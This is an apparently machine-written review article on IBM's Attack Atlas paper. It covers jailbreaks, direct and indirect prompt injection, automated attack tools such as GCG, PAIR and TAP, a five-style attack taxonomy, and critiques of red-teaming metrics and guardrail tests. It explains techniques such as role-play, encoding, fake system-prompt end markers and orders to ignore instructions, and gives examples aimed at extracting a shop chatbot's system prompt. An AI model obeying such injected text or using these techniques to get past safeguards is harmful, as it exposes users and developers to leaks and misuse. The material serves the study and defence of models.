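# Attack Atlas: IBM's taxonomy of single-turn attacks on language models and its critique of red teaming

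## Red teaming of language models before September 2024

*Attack Atlas* (2024), by Rawat, Schoepf and colleagues, is a paper about attacks on large language models and how companies look for them and defend against them. Twelve of its thirteen authors worked at IBM Research, and the other, Stefan Schoepf of the University of Cambridge, was an intern there. They released the paper on 23 September 2024 and presented it that year at a workshop on red teaming generative AI at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses, and blue teaming means building and running its defences. The paper offers a practical look at both, a set of open problems in developing and evaluating defences, and the atlas itself, which sorts attacks made in one message into five styles. Rawat and colleagues wrote for practitioners with a real application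 to protect and a limited budget, and argued that the academic surveys of the time gave such people little guidance.

Attacking a language model requires no special software, because the model follows instructions written in ordinary language. A developer who builds an application on a model usually writes standing instructions for it, called the system prompt, which users do not normally see. The application combines these instructions with the user's input and sends them to the model as a single piece of text. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple template in which the developer tells the model that it is a translation bot, asks it to translate the following sentence into Spanish, and leaves a gap for the user's sentence. If the user enters a new instruction instead, the model may follow it.

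Language models do not reliably separate the developer's text from the user's. Rawat and colleagues treat this as a defining property of the new threats, along with how little an attacker needs (a keyboard and some creativity). The weakness was still present in December 2025, when the UK's National Cyber Security Centre wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" between instructions and data inside a prompt.

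### Jailbreaks, injections and guardrails

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and many add a guardrail, a filter outside the model that blocks suspect inputs or outputs. Llama Guard, a guardrail that appears in many papers of the period, is a small language model that labels a prompt and its reply as safe or unsafe.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce output that its safety training and other safeguards should prevent. A prompt injection is text that overrides an application's instructions. In a direct injection, the user types that text. It doesn't have to defeat a safeguard. For example, a translation bot that recites its own system prompt breaks no safety rule, though its developer may not want it to do so. In an indirect injection, the text is in data that the model reads, such as a web page, source code or the output of another model.

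*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection. It showed that instructions on a web page, invisible to the reader, could steer the Bing chatbot in the browser's sidebar. An attacker could also email the text to an assistant that reads the inbox, or trick people into pasting it themselves. The victim is usually an innocent user, and the possible harms include stolen data, phishing links that seem trustworthy because they come from a search engine, and messages that spread from one email assistant to the next. The paper stressed that these attacks take much less skill than earlier attacks on machine learning.

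Rawat and colleagues separate the three attacks by what the attacker must know. A jailbreak requires knowledge of the model's safeguards, a direct injection requires knowledge of the task the application has given the model, and an indirect injection requires an understanding of the outside sources connected to the application. These requirements fit carefully aimed attacks best, because public websites offered ready-made jailbreaks that a person could paste in without knowing anything about the safeguards. Rawat and colleagues also point out that the methods overlap, since social engineering can serve a jailbreak or an injection equally well.

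Other researchers used different definitions of jailbreaking and prompt injection. Schulhoff and colleagues define jailbreaking as getting a model to do or say unintended things through prompting, which is broad enough to include most injections. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) says that a jailbreak disguises a harmful request as a harmless one, while an injection disguises a user's text as an instruction from the system. Anyone comparing figures across papers from these years has to check which definition each paper uses.

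### What changed from attacks on images

Research on fooling machine learning models is older than chatbots, and much of it concerned image classifiers. The attacker starts from a picture $x$ that a classifier $f$ correctly gives the label $y$, and looks for an altered picture $x'$ such that

$$\|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') \neq y.$$

The number $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the change, typically so that a person would not notice it. Both conditions are easy to check because $\varepsilon$ determines which changes are allowed and the correct label does not depend on who is judging.

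Neither condition holds well for chatbots. An attacker can change the whole prompt, so there is no obvious limit on how far it may differ from a starting point. Searching for an attack is also harder with text. Pixel values vary almost continuously, which lets an attacker follow the gradient, the direction in which the attack improves fastest, whereas text consists of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words). Rawat and colleagues judged the best optimiser for text to be much weaker than the standard one for images.

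Red teamers also have to decide whether an attack has worked. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) compared six automatic judges with the majority view of three experts on 100 pairs of prompts and replies. GPT-4 agreed with the experts 88% of the time. Llama Guard agreed 76% of the time and missed 47% of the jailbreaks, but Chao and colleagues chose it because it seldom called a harmless reply a jailbreak. An attack success rate, the share of attempts judged to have worked, therefore depends a good deal on who or what judges them.

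### Automated attack tools

People found the first jailbreaks by hand. In July 2023 Zou, Wang and colleagues, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), got automatic search to work with a method they named Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. It leaves the harmful request $x$ as it is and adds a suffix $s$, which it adjusts to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\log p(t \mid x, s),$$

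where $t$ is an agreeable opening to the reply. The idea is that a model which has begun by agreeing will tend to carry on. At each step GCG uses gradients to shortlist replacements for every token in the suffix, tries a random batch of them and keeps the best one.

This requires access to the model's internals, and the suffixes usually read as gibberish. People were alarmed that suffixes developed on one model also worked on others. Zou and colleagues developed suffixes on small open models and tested them on commercial ones with 388 harmful requests. Counting an attack as successful if at least one of several suffixes worked, they succeeded on 86.6% of requests with GPT-3.5 and 46.9% with GPT-4, but only 2.1% with Claude 2.

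Chao and colleagues instead had one language model attack another in readable prose. Their method, Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), needs only the ability to send messages to the target. An attacking model writes a prompt, the target replies, a judge scores the reply, and the attacker uses the score to revise its prompt. The attacker's instructions suggest approaches such as role-play or an appeal to authority. PAIR made at most 90 queries per goal, against roughly 256,000 for GCG. It succeeded on 88% of goals with the open model Vicuna and 48% with GPT-4, but only 4% with Llama 2 and 0% with Claude 2.

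*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extends PAIR with a method called Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). In each round, the attacking model writes several variants of a prompt. An evaluator discards the off-topic ones and, after the target replies, keeps the most promising for the next round. Against GPT-4 Turbo, TAP succeeded on 84% of requests with an average of 22.5 queries, compared with 44% and 47.1 queries for PAIR. Most of the gain came from using several variants, since success fell to 48% with only one per round. When Llama Guard screened GPT-4 Turbo's replies, TAP still succeeded on 80% of requests.

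These percentages differ across papers. Chao and colleagues reported 48% for PAIR on GPT-4, while Mehrotra and colleagues measured 60% using a different version of GPT-4, a different set of requests and a different judge.

PAIR and TAP work on one harmful goal at a time. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) searches for a varied set of prompts, using a grid of ten risk categories by ten attack styles, such as role-play and misspellings. Each cell holds the strongest prompt found so far for that combination. A language model rewrites a prompt from one cell to suit another, a judge compares the target's replies to the new prompt and the one already there, and the more effective prompt is kept. After 2,000 rounds against small Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, about 92% of the 100 prompts in the grid drew unsafe replies. This test is easier than PAIR's because any unsafe reply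 counted, even if it did not fulfil a particular request. The prompts also vary only across the risk categories and attack styles that the researchers choose in advance. *RainbowPlus* (2025) later allowed several prompts per cell but kept the grid.

PyRIT is Microsoft's open-source toolkit for running attacks on language models. *PyRIT* (2024), by Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, describes its parts: converters that misspell, encode or translate a prompt, scorers that assess the reply, a memory that stores every exchange, and orchestrators that combine these into a single-turn or multi-turn attack. The toolkit includes GCG, PAIR and TAP. The paper came out in October 2024, but the tool was already public, and Microsoft's red team had used it in more than 100 operations. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) credits PyRIT with moving that team from fully manual probing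 to work supported by automation.

In one trial of PyRIT, GPT-4o played the public game Gandalf, in which a chatbot guards a password behind defences that get stronger with each level. It extracted the passwords for the first four of ten levels. This kind of test is closer to an attack on an application than a list of forbidden questions is.

### AdvBench and its descendants

Researchers who tested attacks needed harmful things to ask for, and many took them from the same place. Zou and colleagues had published AdvBench along with GCG. It has 500 harmful strings, which the attacker tries to make the model reproduce exactly, and 500 harmful behaviours, written as instructions, which the model should refuse. The second list became the popular one. (The released file holds 520 prompts, according to *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026).)

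*HarmBench* (2024), a rival benchmark, reports that AdvBench has only 58 distinct behaviours once near-duplicates are removed. Chao and colleagues selected 50 of AdvBench's requests, and Mehrotra and colleagues ran their main tests on that subset. As a check, Mehrotra's group also built a second set of 123 requests, but they had an uncensored model write these as variants of the same 50. *JailbreakBench* (2024) was more independent, with 18 of its 100 behaviours taken from AdvBench and 55 new ones.

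Much of the evidence on jailbreaks in 2024 rested on a few dozen kinds of harmful request, which was one of Rawat and colleagues' criticisms of the field. The samples were small partly because an attack that adapts to its target needs many queries per goal. *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) still runs its adaptive tests on only 50 behaviours, though it draws them at random from HarmBench.

### Earlier attempts to classify attacks

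The first classifications sorted attacks by the attacker's aim. In 2022, Perez and Ribeiro distinguished goal hijacking, where the attacker turns the model to a new task, from prompt leaking, where the attacker extracts the system prompt. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* still used that division in 2023. Greshake and colleagues sorted indirect injections by the threat they pose, such as fraud or intrusion. They decided against sorting by technique because they expected techniques to change as models improved. This is a fair objection to schemes that sort by technique, as *Attack Atlas* later did.

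The largest effort to sort attacks by technique was HackAPrompt, a public competition that Schulhoff and colleagues ran in 2023. More than 2,800 people took part and wrote over 600,000 prompts against GPT-3, ChatGPT and FLAN-T5. In each of ten challenges, competitors saw an application's prompt with a gap in it and had to fill the gap so that the model printed a set phrase or revealed a hidden key. They solved nine challenges within the first few days, but nobody solved the tenth, which allowed only emojis. Of the 41,596 prompts in the final submissions, 83.2% worked, compared with 7.7% of the 560,161 tried in the competition's playground.

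Schulhoff and colleagues then documented 29 techniques. They collected the names already in the literature, merged synonyms, and added techniques that competitors had invented. They also recorded which techniques are special cases or components of others. For example, their "context ignoring attack" combines a plain command with an order to disregard earlier instructions.

The collection is rich, but the rules of the contest shaped it. Scoring favoured short prompts and gave double points for beating ChatGPT. One celebrated technique, the context overflow attack, padded the input with thousands of characters so that the model had room for only a few words of reply. This helps greatly when the rules demand an exact phrase, but is much less useful to someone who wants a long answer.

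The scheme was also hard to apply. When GPT-4 sorted 1,000 of the prompts, it agreed with the researchers' labels about 75% of the time. The HackAPrompt paper identifies the most common technique after plain and compound instructions as context ignoring attacks in its text, but as context continuation attacks in the caption to its chart.

Rawat and colleagues found fault with all the existing schemes. They considered Rainbow Teaming's too broad. Work by Zeng and colleagues on persuading models covered only one type of attack. They thought three others were too detailed to give practitioners a clear and simple guide: HackAPrompt; WildTeaming, a 2024 study that drew on jailbreaks found in the wild; and CyberSecEval 2, a suite of cybersecurity tests.

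The criticism of HackAPrompt is the easiest to accept, given the results of its own labelling. The criticism of Rainbow Teaming is weaker, because its ten styles were meant as instructions for a program that writes prompts, not as a classification of the whole field, and ten categories are hardly broader than five. Rawat and colleagues also drew on several of these schemes for the finer subdivisions of their own taxonomy.

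## The taxonomy: five styles of single-turn attack

Rawat and colleagues sort attacks by the text of the prompt alone. They consider its syntax, form and meaning, from surface features such as the arrangement of words to underlying intent such as manipulation. They ignore who or what wrote the prompt and what harm it is meant to cause. A role-play typed by a person therefore has the same style as one generated by TAP, whether the goal is a bomb recipe or a discount code. A red team can list its goals separately and try each one in every style, much as Rainbow Teaming does with its grid.

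The taxonomy covers only attacks made in one message. Rawat and colleagues leave multi-turn attacks, and attacks that use images or sound, for later work. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025), an overview of red teaming, describes single-turn tests as ideal for applications with no memory of the conversation, but says they miss attacks that show their effect only after several exchanges. Tools such as PAIR and TAP are within the taxonomy's scope because, although they send the target many messages during a search, each prompt they produce works as a single message.

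### The five styles

| Style | What it relies on | Sub-types (finer divisions in brackets) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct instructions | Weak or missing safeguards | None |
| Encoded interactions | Text that the model can interpret but its safeguards may not catch | Payload splitting; output encoding (enforced style, surrogate modality); typos and misspellings; nesting; obfuscation (pseudonyms, word games and puzzles); token smuggling; low-resource language (uncommon dialects, slang) |
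| Social hacking | The model's facility with human conversation | Embedded conversation; historical context; role-playing scenario; leading response; virtualization (hypotheticals, orders to ignore instructions); detailed instruction; persuasion |
| Context overload | The effect of a crowded prompt on the model | N-shot; repeated tokens; irrelevant distraction |
| Specialized tokens | Strings optimised to make an attack work | None |

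A direct instruction is a plain question or request. Rawat and colleagues classify attacks by the form of the text, not its location, so the same words still count as this style when an attacker plants them in a web page that the model will process. They call that an indirect instruction attack. As of July 2025, IBM's online catalogue of AI risks has separate entries for the two, *Direct instructions attack risk for AI* and *Indirect instructions attack risk for AI*. Their descriptions open with the same sentence and differ only on whether the instructions are in external data. A team that adopts the taxonomy has to record the location separately, because it matters to a defender.

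Encoded interactions change the form of a request but not its aim. In payload splitting, the attacker breaks a request into parts that look harmless separately and has the model put them together. Token smuggling puts the request into Morse code, Base64 (a standard way of writing data as letters and digits) or a similar code. Obfuscation hides it behind a code word or makes it the answer to a puzzle, and nesting places it inside another task. In output encoding, the attacker changes the form of the reply, for example by asking for a particular style. Encoded interactions also include misspellings, dialects and slang, on the theory that safety training covers them poorly.

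Social hacking is the most varied style. The attacker may give the model a character to play, set the request in a past era or an imaginary world, or write out a fictitious conversation in which a model has already agreed. The attacker may also ask the model to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase (a leading response) or give it a long set of rules to follow (a detailed instruction). Persuasion uses arguments and appeals from psychology and the social sciences. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), who later mapped the atlas onto their own taxonomy of prompt injections in *SoK*, count 40 sub-categories of persuasion, all from Zeng and colleagues.

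Context overload fills the prompt with material that makes the model more likely to comply. An N-shot attack uses examples of a model complying with harmful requests. Other versions repeat a token or phrase before the request, or surround the request with irrelevant description. Another style, specialized tokens, uses optimised strings such as the suffixes GCG generates.

Most of the sub-types came from the schemes that Rawat and colleagues had criticised. They credit Rainbow Teaming for misspellings, dialects, slang and historical settings, and WildTeaming for nesting, pseudonyms and distraction. Their description of repeated tokens closely follows the wording of *CyberSecEval 2* (2024). That suite listed few-shot attacks, which include a few examples of compliance, separately from many-shot attacks, which include a long list of them. The atlas combines the two as N-shot. It mainly adds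 the five top-level headings under which a practitioner can file the sub-types.

### One request in five styles

Suppose a red team wants to find out whether a shop's chatbot will reveal its system prompt. A tester using a direct instruction asks the chatbot to show the prompt. Rawat and colleagues note that this may work against a poorly protected system.

For an encoded interaction, the tester might write the same question in Morse code, or ask for the answer in another language so that an output filter looking for the English text misses it. For social hacking, the tester could claim to be a new engineer who has to check the chatbot's settings before the shop opens. A context overload attack would begin with dozens of invented questions and answers in which other chatbots recite their instructions, and end with the real question. For specialized tokens, the tester would run an optimiser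 such as GCG on a model whose internals are available, add the resulting gibberish to the plain question, and hope that it also works on the shop's model.

All five have the same goal and are direct injections by the definitions in the previous section. But the example shows that some definitions of the styles are loose. The paper's detailed list describes a direct instruction as a request for harmful content, and several of the social hacking entries also refer to harmful content. A shop's system prompt is confidential but hardly harmful. The main text's broader definition, which covers any undesirable response from the application, fits injections better.

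Suppose the tester asks the chatbot to play a retired shop assistant recalling the rules of the old job, and to give those rules as JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. The role-playing is social hacking, and the demand for JSON is output encoding, a type of encoded interaction. Rawat and colleagues call such a combination a *mixed technique*, which they list alongside the five styles.

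The JSON's finer label is less clear. The closest is surrogate modality, which Rawat and colleagues define as presenting the harmful request as JSON, a spreadsheet file or a Python script. But they list it under output encoding, which concerns the form of the reply. A prompt written in JSON and a prompt that asks for an answer in JSON would therefore get the same label, although an input filter could catch only the first by its format.

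"Mixed technique" is also a poor label on its own, because it does not record which techniques were mixed. If the shop's chatbot fails this test, its developers need to know whether the role-play or the JSON was responsible, so they would naturally try each separately. A team would do better to label the prompt with both techniques.

Rawat and colleagues do not specify how different the attack types in a mixed technique must be. They define a mixed technique as a combination of attack types from their list, which includes both styles and sub-types. Their own example of a jailbreak sets up a game, invents an unrestricted language model with a human name, and gives rules for when this character should answer. It combines role-play, a hypothetical and arguably a detailed instruction, all of which fall under social hacking. The example is mixed if combining sub-types of one style is enough, but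 it is plain social hacking if the technique must combine different styles. If sub-types are enough, a large share of real jailbreaks would be mixed, and the five styles would separate fewer of them.

The paper's example of a direct injection is harder to classify. It opens with a fake marker suggesting that the system prompt has ended, then asks the model to spell-check and print the text above. The spell-checking request is a form of nesting, but the fake marker fits none of the sub-types. The closest match is a mention of "complex formatting" in the general definition of encoded interactions.

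### Where the styles overlap

Rawat and colleagues admit that the styles overlap. They say specialized tokens can be seen as a form of encoding, and extreme nesting or a very long social scenario may resemble context overload. The overlap is a minor problem when the styles are used as a checklist, since a team that tests a prompt under either heading has still tested it. It matters more to anyone counting attacks by style or comparing a guardrail's results across styles.

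Specialized tokens also fit the sorting rule poorly. Rawat and colleagues describe them as often algorithmically designed, and their detailed list calls them optimised, which describes the string's origin. A reader of the prompt sees only gibberish. If someone typed random characters that happened to work, the rule would require the same label, so the description would have to drop the word "optimised". Damianakis and Psounis classify such strings by appearance and put them under obfuscation.

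The leading response attack asks in plain words for the agreeable opening that GCG's suffixes are meant to produce. Although both attacks exploit the same tendency, the first is classified as social hacking and the second as a specialized token attack. This follows the paper's rule, because the texts look nothing alike. A defender might still prefer to group them, since a check on how replies begin could help against both, while a filter for gibberish would stop only the suffix.

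The low-resource sub-type covers languages and dialects for which a model had too little training data, so the same sentence may qualify for one model but not another. Rawat and colleagues acknowledge that the set of low-resource languages will change as models improve.

Embedded conversation and N-shot are the hardest styles to tell apart, since both put invented exchanges in the prompt. Rawat and colleagues take the embedded conversation style from work on the "single-turn crescendo attack", which packs an escalating conversation into one message.

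One reasonable way to tell embedded conversations from N-shot prompts is to check whether the exchanges depend on each other. In the shop example, an embedded conversation might show a customer and a chatbot discussing how the chatbot works, with each answer revealing a little more than the last. An N-shot prompt would show a series of unrelated customers who each ask for the instructions and get them. Shuffling the exchanges would ruin the embedded conversation but wouldn't weaken the N-shot prompt. Attack Atlas doesn't give this test, and some prompts would be borderline even with it. Damianakis and Psounis classify embedded conversations as fabricated dialogue, along with N-shot attacks whose examples are written as labelled turns.

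Length does not separate them either. The definition of N-shot sets no minimum for N, so two short examples would count as context overload even though they would not overload the context. This could mislead a defender, because Rawat and colleagues suggest that an application that accepts only short English sentences may not need a defence against context overload. That is sensible for a prompt with hundreds of examples, but two examples might fit within the limit.

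Rawat and colleagues also put orders to ignore earlier instructions in an odd place. They list them under virtualization, the sub-type for imaginary scenarios and personas, but a bare command to disregard the system prompt involves no imaginary scenario. A newcomer would probably look for it under direct instructions.

### Evidence from text similarity

Rawat and colleagues support the grouping with a comparison of datasets. A program turns each prompt into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together. The cosine similarity of two vectors $u$ and $v$ is

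$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Rawat and colleagues report that prompts within a standard dataset resemble each other closely, while different datasets are quite dissimilar. They then combined the datasets by attack style, and report that similarity within the sets improved.

Attack Atlas plots these results without quoting values in the text, and it describes them in two conflicting ways. The main text treats low cosine similarity as a sign that datasets differ. The appendix describes the similarity between styles as "higher (more dissimilar)" and the similarity within them as "lower (more similar)". That wording would fit cosine distance, usually defined as $1 - \cos(u,v)$, which rises as texts become less similar. Both passages are meant to support the claim that prompts within a style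 are alike and the styles differ, but the wording leaves unclear whether an "improvement" is a rise or a fall in the number.

The improvement is puzzling for another reason. Suppose each vector has length 1 and a dataset's vectors have the mean $m$. The average similarity over all pairs in the dataset is then $\|m\|^2$ (this counts each prompt's pairing with itself, which hardly matters in a large set). If two datasets with means $m_1$ and $m_2$ make up shares $w$ and $1-w$ of a combined group, the group's average similarity is

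$$\|w m_1 + (1-w) m_2\|^2 \;\le\; w\|m_1\|^2 + (1-w)\|m_2\|^2.$$

So merging datasets can't make them more alike, on average, than they were separately. An average over styles can still be higher than an average over datasets, because merging changes how much weight each dataset gets, but we would learn little about the styles from that. If Rawat and colleagues used the ordinary average over pairs, the improvement must come from some change like this in the comparison, and they don't explain which.

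A more informative test would randomly sort the same datasets into groups of the same sizes many times, then check whether the groups based on the five styles are tighter than the random ones. The paper reports no such test. Its evidence also doesn't cover encoded interactions or context overload, because none of the listed datasets is assigned to either style. Most datasets received a single label as a whole, so the comparison can't show whether two people would sort individual prompts the same way.

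Two prompts can also have similar vectors because they are about the same subject, or because one author wrote both from a template. Rawat and colleagues observe that many prompts in one of their datasets, a collection of attempts to override instructions in the game Gandalf, start with much the same phrase. We would expect high similarity within that dataset whether or not attack style is a useful category.

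Damianakis and Psounis studied this problem with 4,663 prompt injection templates, using their own categories. They removed the attackers' actual requests, had a program cluster the templates, and compared the clusters with labels for how each template was built. With an ordinary encoder, the clusters matched the labels only modestly. Instructing the encoder to represent construction raised one chance-corrected measure of agreement from 0.36 to 0.51, where 1 is a perfect match. Even then, templates from different benchmarks that used identical techniques shared a cluster in only 0.3% of pairs, compared with 15% of random pairs. The wording of each benchmark still affected the clusters. This is good reason to suspect that similarity between prompts partly reflects who compiled the dataset, although the study did not test the five styles.

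The comparison supports the more modest claim that datasets of the time differed a lot, so a guardrail that did well on one might do badly on another. It gives little support for choosing these five styles over some other grouping.

### The claim to be first

Organised analyses of attacks existed before the atlas, which Rawat and colleagues call "the first intuitive and organized analysis of single-turn input attack vectors". HackAPrompt's list of 29 techniques, which they cite, is one, but others are missing from their references. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (May 2023) remarked that no taxonomy of jailbreak methods existed, and supplied one. Three of its authors independently sorted a collection of prompts, starting from eight patterns in a technical report, and agreed on ten. They allowed a prompt to have several patterns, which avoids the problem with "mixed technique".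 Later that year, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) identified 12 strategies and 35 techniques in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, a study of how and why people attack language models.

*Don't Listen To Me* (2024) offers the closest alternative. Its researchers collected 448 jailbreak prompts from forums, websites and chat groups and sorted them into five categories, one of them for hybrids, with finer patterns within the categories. This taxonomy is about as short and simple as the atlas and came out six months earlier. *JailbreakLens* (2024) analysed the text in more detail, dividing jailbreaks into sentences and sorting these into eight types of component. Two of its authors and an outside expert coded the prompts separately before merging their results. Rawat and colleagues do not report such a check for their own categories.

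Some earlier surveys organised attacks differently. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024) grouped them by the model capability they exploit, and *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) based its taxonomy on a threat model, an account of how an attacker could reach the system.

Rawat and colleagues call the atlas "intuitive", but this is a hope, because they did not test whether practitioners find it easier to use than the alternatives. It would be easier to defend the narrower claim that the atlas covers jailbreaks and injections, both hand-written and optimised, under five headings that fit on one page, while several earlier classifications covered only jailbreaks. Its novelty is in the selection and the brevity, since nearly all of the attacks in it already had names.

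## What the paper found wrong with red teaming and guardrail tests

Rawat and colleagues present their criticism as six short "insights", three for red teams and three for blue teams. They use existing literature to argue for most of them, and support the ones about guardrails with a small experiment.

### Goals depend on the application

A red team has to know what an application is for before it can decide which outputs count as failures. Rawat and colleagues give the example of a question about building a bomb, which may be malicious in a general chatbot but relevant to a defence organisation's work. They also say that a shop's chatbot needs tests with toxic input, while a tool that summarises internal documents probably doesn't. (The summariser could still meet an indirect injection in one of those documents, so it needs other tests.)

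Attack Atlas objects to the field's reliance on AdvBench, a short list of forbidden questions. The list leaves out leaked system prompts, denial of service and much else that can go wrong in an application. It can also make a model look safer than it is, since rephrasing a request may make an attack more likely to succeed.

Microsoft's red team reached a similar view from its own work. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* recommends starting from the harm an attack could do and working back to the ways of causing it. The same model poses much more risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps with creative writing. The model's abilities also matter. A small model that can't read Base64 can't follow instructions written in it, so testing it with Base64 attacks is probably a waste of money.

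### Likely and severe attacks first

No red team has the resources to try every attack on every goal. Rawat and colleagues point out that the testing also never ends, because developers keep changing the model, the system prompt and the documents the application searches.

Ready-made sets of attack prompts are cheap, but their creators often tailored them to particular models and goals. Another model may resist them and still be vulnerable to other attacks. The prompts that automated tools such as GCG, TAP and PyRIT produce also depend on the target model and the starting examples. An update to the target can make GCG's suffixes much less effective. Rawat and colleagues also say that PAIR and TAP produce repetitive prompts and stray from the goal, although TAP has a step for discarding off-topic prompts.

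Attack Atlas concludes that practitioners should prioritise attacks that are both likely and severe. For example, persuasion-based attacks are easy to write and to adapt to new defences, whereas gradient-based attacks need computing power and access to the model's internals.

This advice assumes that real attackers mostly use simple methods. The premise comes from *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), which covers the security of machine learning in general and has no case study of a chatbot. Its main evidence on attackers' methods is about phishing. In July 2022, a security company's detector marked 9,174 web pages as uncertain. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they had 100 that looked like attempts to fool the detector, and examined how each worked. The most common tricks, none of which requires computing a gradient,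 were altering the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) and cropping (20).

The sample contains only pages that left the detector unsure, so the analysts would never have seen a page optimised well enough for the detector to confidently pass it as harmless. Apruzzese and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can be certain from a finished page how its maker produced it. When they presented the work in February 2023, they asked whether real attackers compute gradients and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

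Their other evidence is mostly about how hard attacks are to carry out. A spammer on Facebook has to get past checks for automation, fake accounts and unusual activity before reaching the classifier that inspects content, which makes it hard to send the many queries that some attacks need. They also looked at a 2021 contest in evading phishing detectors. The winners needed only 320 queries, but two people spent 42 days on the attack. The third-placed contestant used 608 queries but worked alone and finished in 12 days. Query counts alone are therefore a poor measure of the human effort behind an attack. The winners also relied on sophisticated changes to the pages' code and a lot of expertise, so an attack without gradients isn't necessarily simple.

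For language models, Microsoft's experience is better evidence. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* reports that basic techniques often work as well as gradient-based ones, and that hand-written jailbreaks circulate on forums much more widely than adversarial suffixes. But some hand-written attacks are elaborate. In one operation, the team used prompts in a low-resource language to discover an application's internal functions, then used an indirect injection to generate a script that ran those functions and extracted private user data. Microsoft's experience also mostly shows what works for a professional red team, which may not be what criminals try.

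*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024) surveyed 271 practitioners and found that the assumptions behind the six most studied kinds of attack all apply somewhere in practice, though researchers often assume that the attacker has more access than is usual.

Rawat and colleagues concede that organisations still have to evaluate unlikely but severe events, for ethical reasons and to comply with regulations. They don't say how much of a limited budget should go to these evaluations, which is the hard part of the decision. A difficult attack can also quickly become more likely once someone publishes it.

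### What counts as success

Academic researchers who study attacks compete for the highest success rate. Rawat and colleagues think this is the wrong aim for a company, which should expect some attack to work and needs to know how much harm it would do. If a model responds to a request for malware with code that doesn't run, researchers may count a jailbreak even though the code is harmless. A high success rate for specialised prompts can also exaggerate the risk if the application is unlikely to receive them.

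Attack Atlas also criticises the usual ways of judging replies. Keyword matching looks for phrases of refusal, such as an apology. It misses a reply that apologises and then gives the harmful answer, and it counts an irrelevant reply as a successful attack because it contains no apology. A language model can judge replies instead, but its verdicts vary with its size, its instructions and how the reply is presented, and the text it is judging may jailbreak it.

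Rawat and colleagues therefore want each team to define success for its own application. With the shop's chatbot from the previous section, a judge of harmful content might not flag a perfect copy of the system prompt, and a refusal detector would count an invented prompt as a leak. Comparing the chatbot's answer with the real system prompt would classify both cases correctly.

More recent work strengthens this criticism. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a study that reported success rates of 89% for a new attack and 31% for GCG on the same model. The new attack had 392 chances per request and GCG had one. If a request has even a 1% chance of working each time, the chance of at least one success is

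$$1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 0.98.$$

They also sent plain harmful requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that makes replies more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge. Some of the requests that study labeled harmful were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps.

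Errors by the judge can distort comparisons as well. Let $\alpha$ be the true share of successful attacks, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and $f$ the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. The expected success rate is then

$$t\alpha + f(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two models that both have a true attack success rate of 50%, scored by a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if, for instance, the judge's true positive rate $t$ and false positive rate $f$ are 0.76 and 0.16 for one model and 0.90 and 0.30 for the other. The second model looks less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on its replies.

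### Advice for building guardrails

Many companies use a model through an interface and can't retrain it, so guardrails are often their main defence. A red team looks for attacks that succeed, but Rawat and colleagues argue that a guardrail on inputs should block attempts as well. It has to act before the model replies, when nobody knows whether the attack would have worked. It should also recognise variants of a forbidden request, such as one with odd spacing or in Spanish.

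A guardrail that blocks attempted attacks is stricter than one that blocks only successful attacks. If it blocks anything that resembles an attack, it will also refuse harmless role-play. A team therefore has to define which inputs the application should accept and find enough examples of them for training and testing.

Rawat and colleagues doubt that one guardrail can handle all attacks. Elaborate role-play is often easy for a classifier to recognise, and a simple rule can catch a malicious web address. They also warn that a classifier may learn superficial features, such as the stock opening of many Gandalf prompts. A guardrail must also be fast enough, fit in the available memory and read prompts as long as those the model accepts, in pieces if necessary.

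Attack Atlas recommends testing guardrails on many datasets and attack styles, including harmless prompts and out-of-distribution data, which comes from sources not used to train the classifier. Some benchmarks at the time had only a few hundred samples.

### The guardrail experiment

To show how much the choice of test matters, Rawat and colleagues ran five defences on 19 datasets, using at most 200 test prompts from each. Eleven datasets contain attacks, seven contain harmless prompts, and one, XSTest, has both.

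They trained one of the defences themselves by fine-tuning BERT, a small language model often used to classify text. Llama-Guard 2 is a later version of the guardrail described earlier, and Azure AI Content Safety is a Microsoft service. SmoothLLM makes several altered copies of a prompt to try to disrupt any attack in it, so that the model refuses. They included Vicuna-7b, an ordinary chat model, for its own tendency to refuse.

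The table gives the share of prompts that each defence flagged or refused in some of the datasets. A good defence has high figures for attacks and low figures for harmless prompts.

| Dataset | BERT | SmoothLLM | Vicuna-7b | Azure | Llama-Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Attacks* | | | | | |
| Harmful behaviours (plain AdvBench requests) | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| GCG | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.84 |
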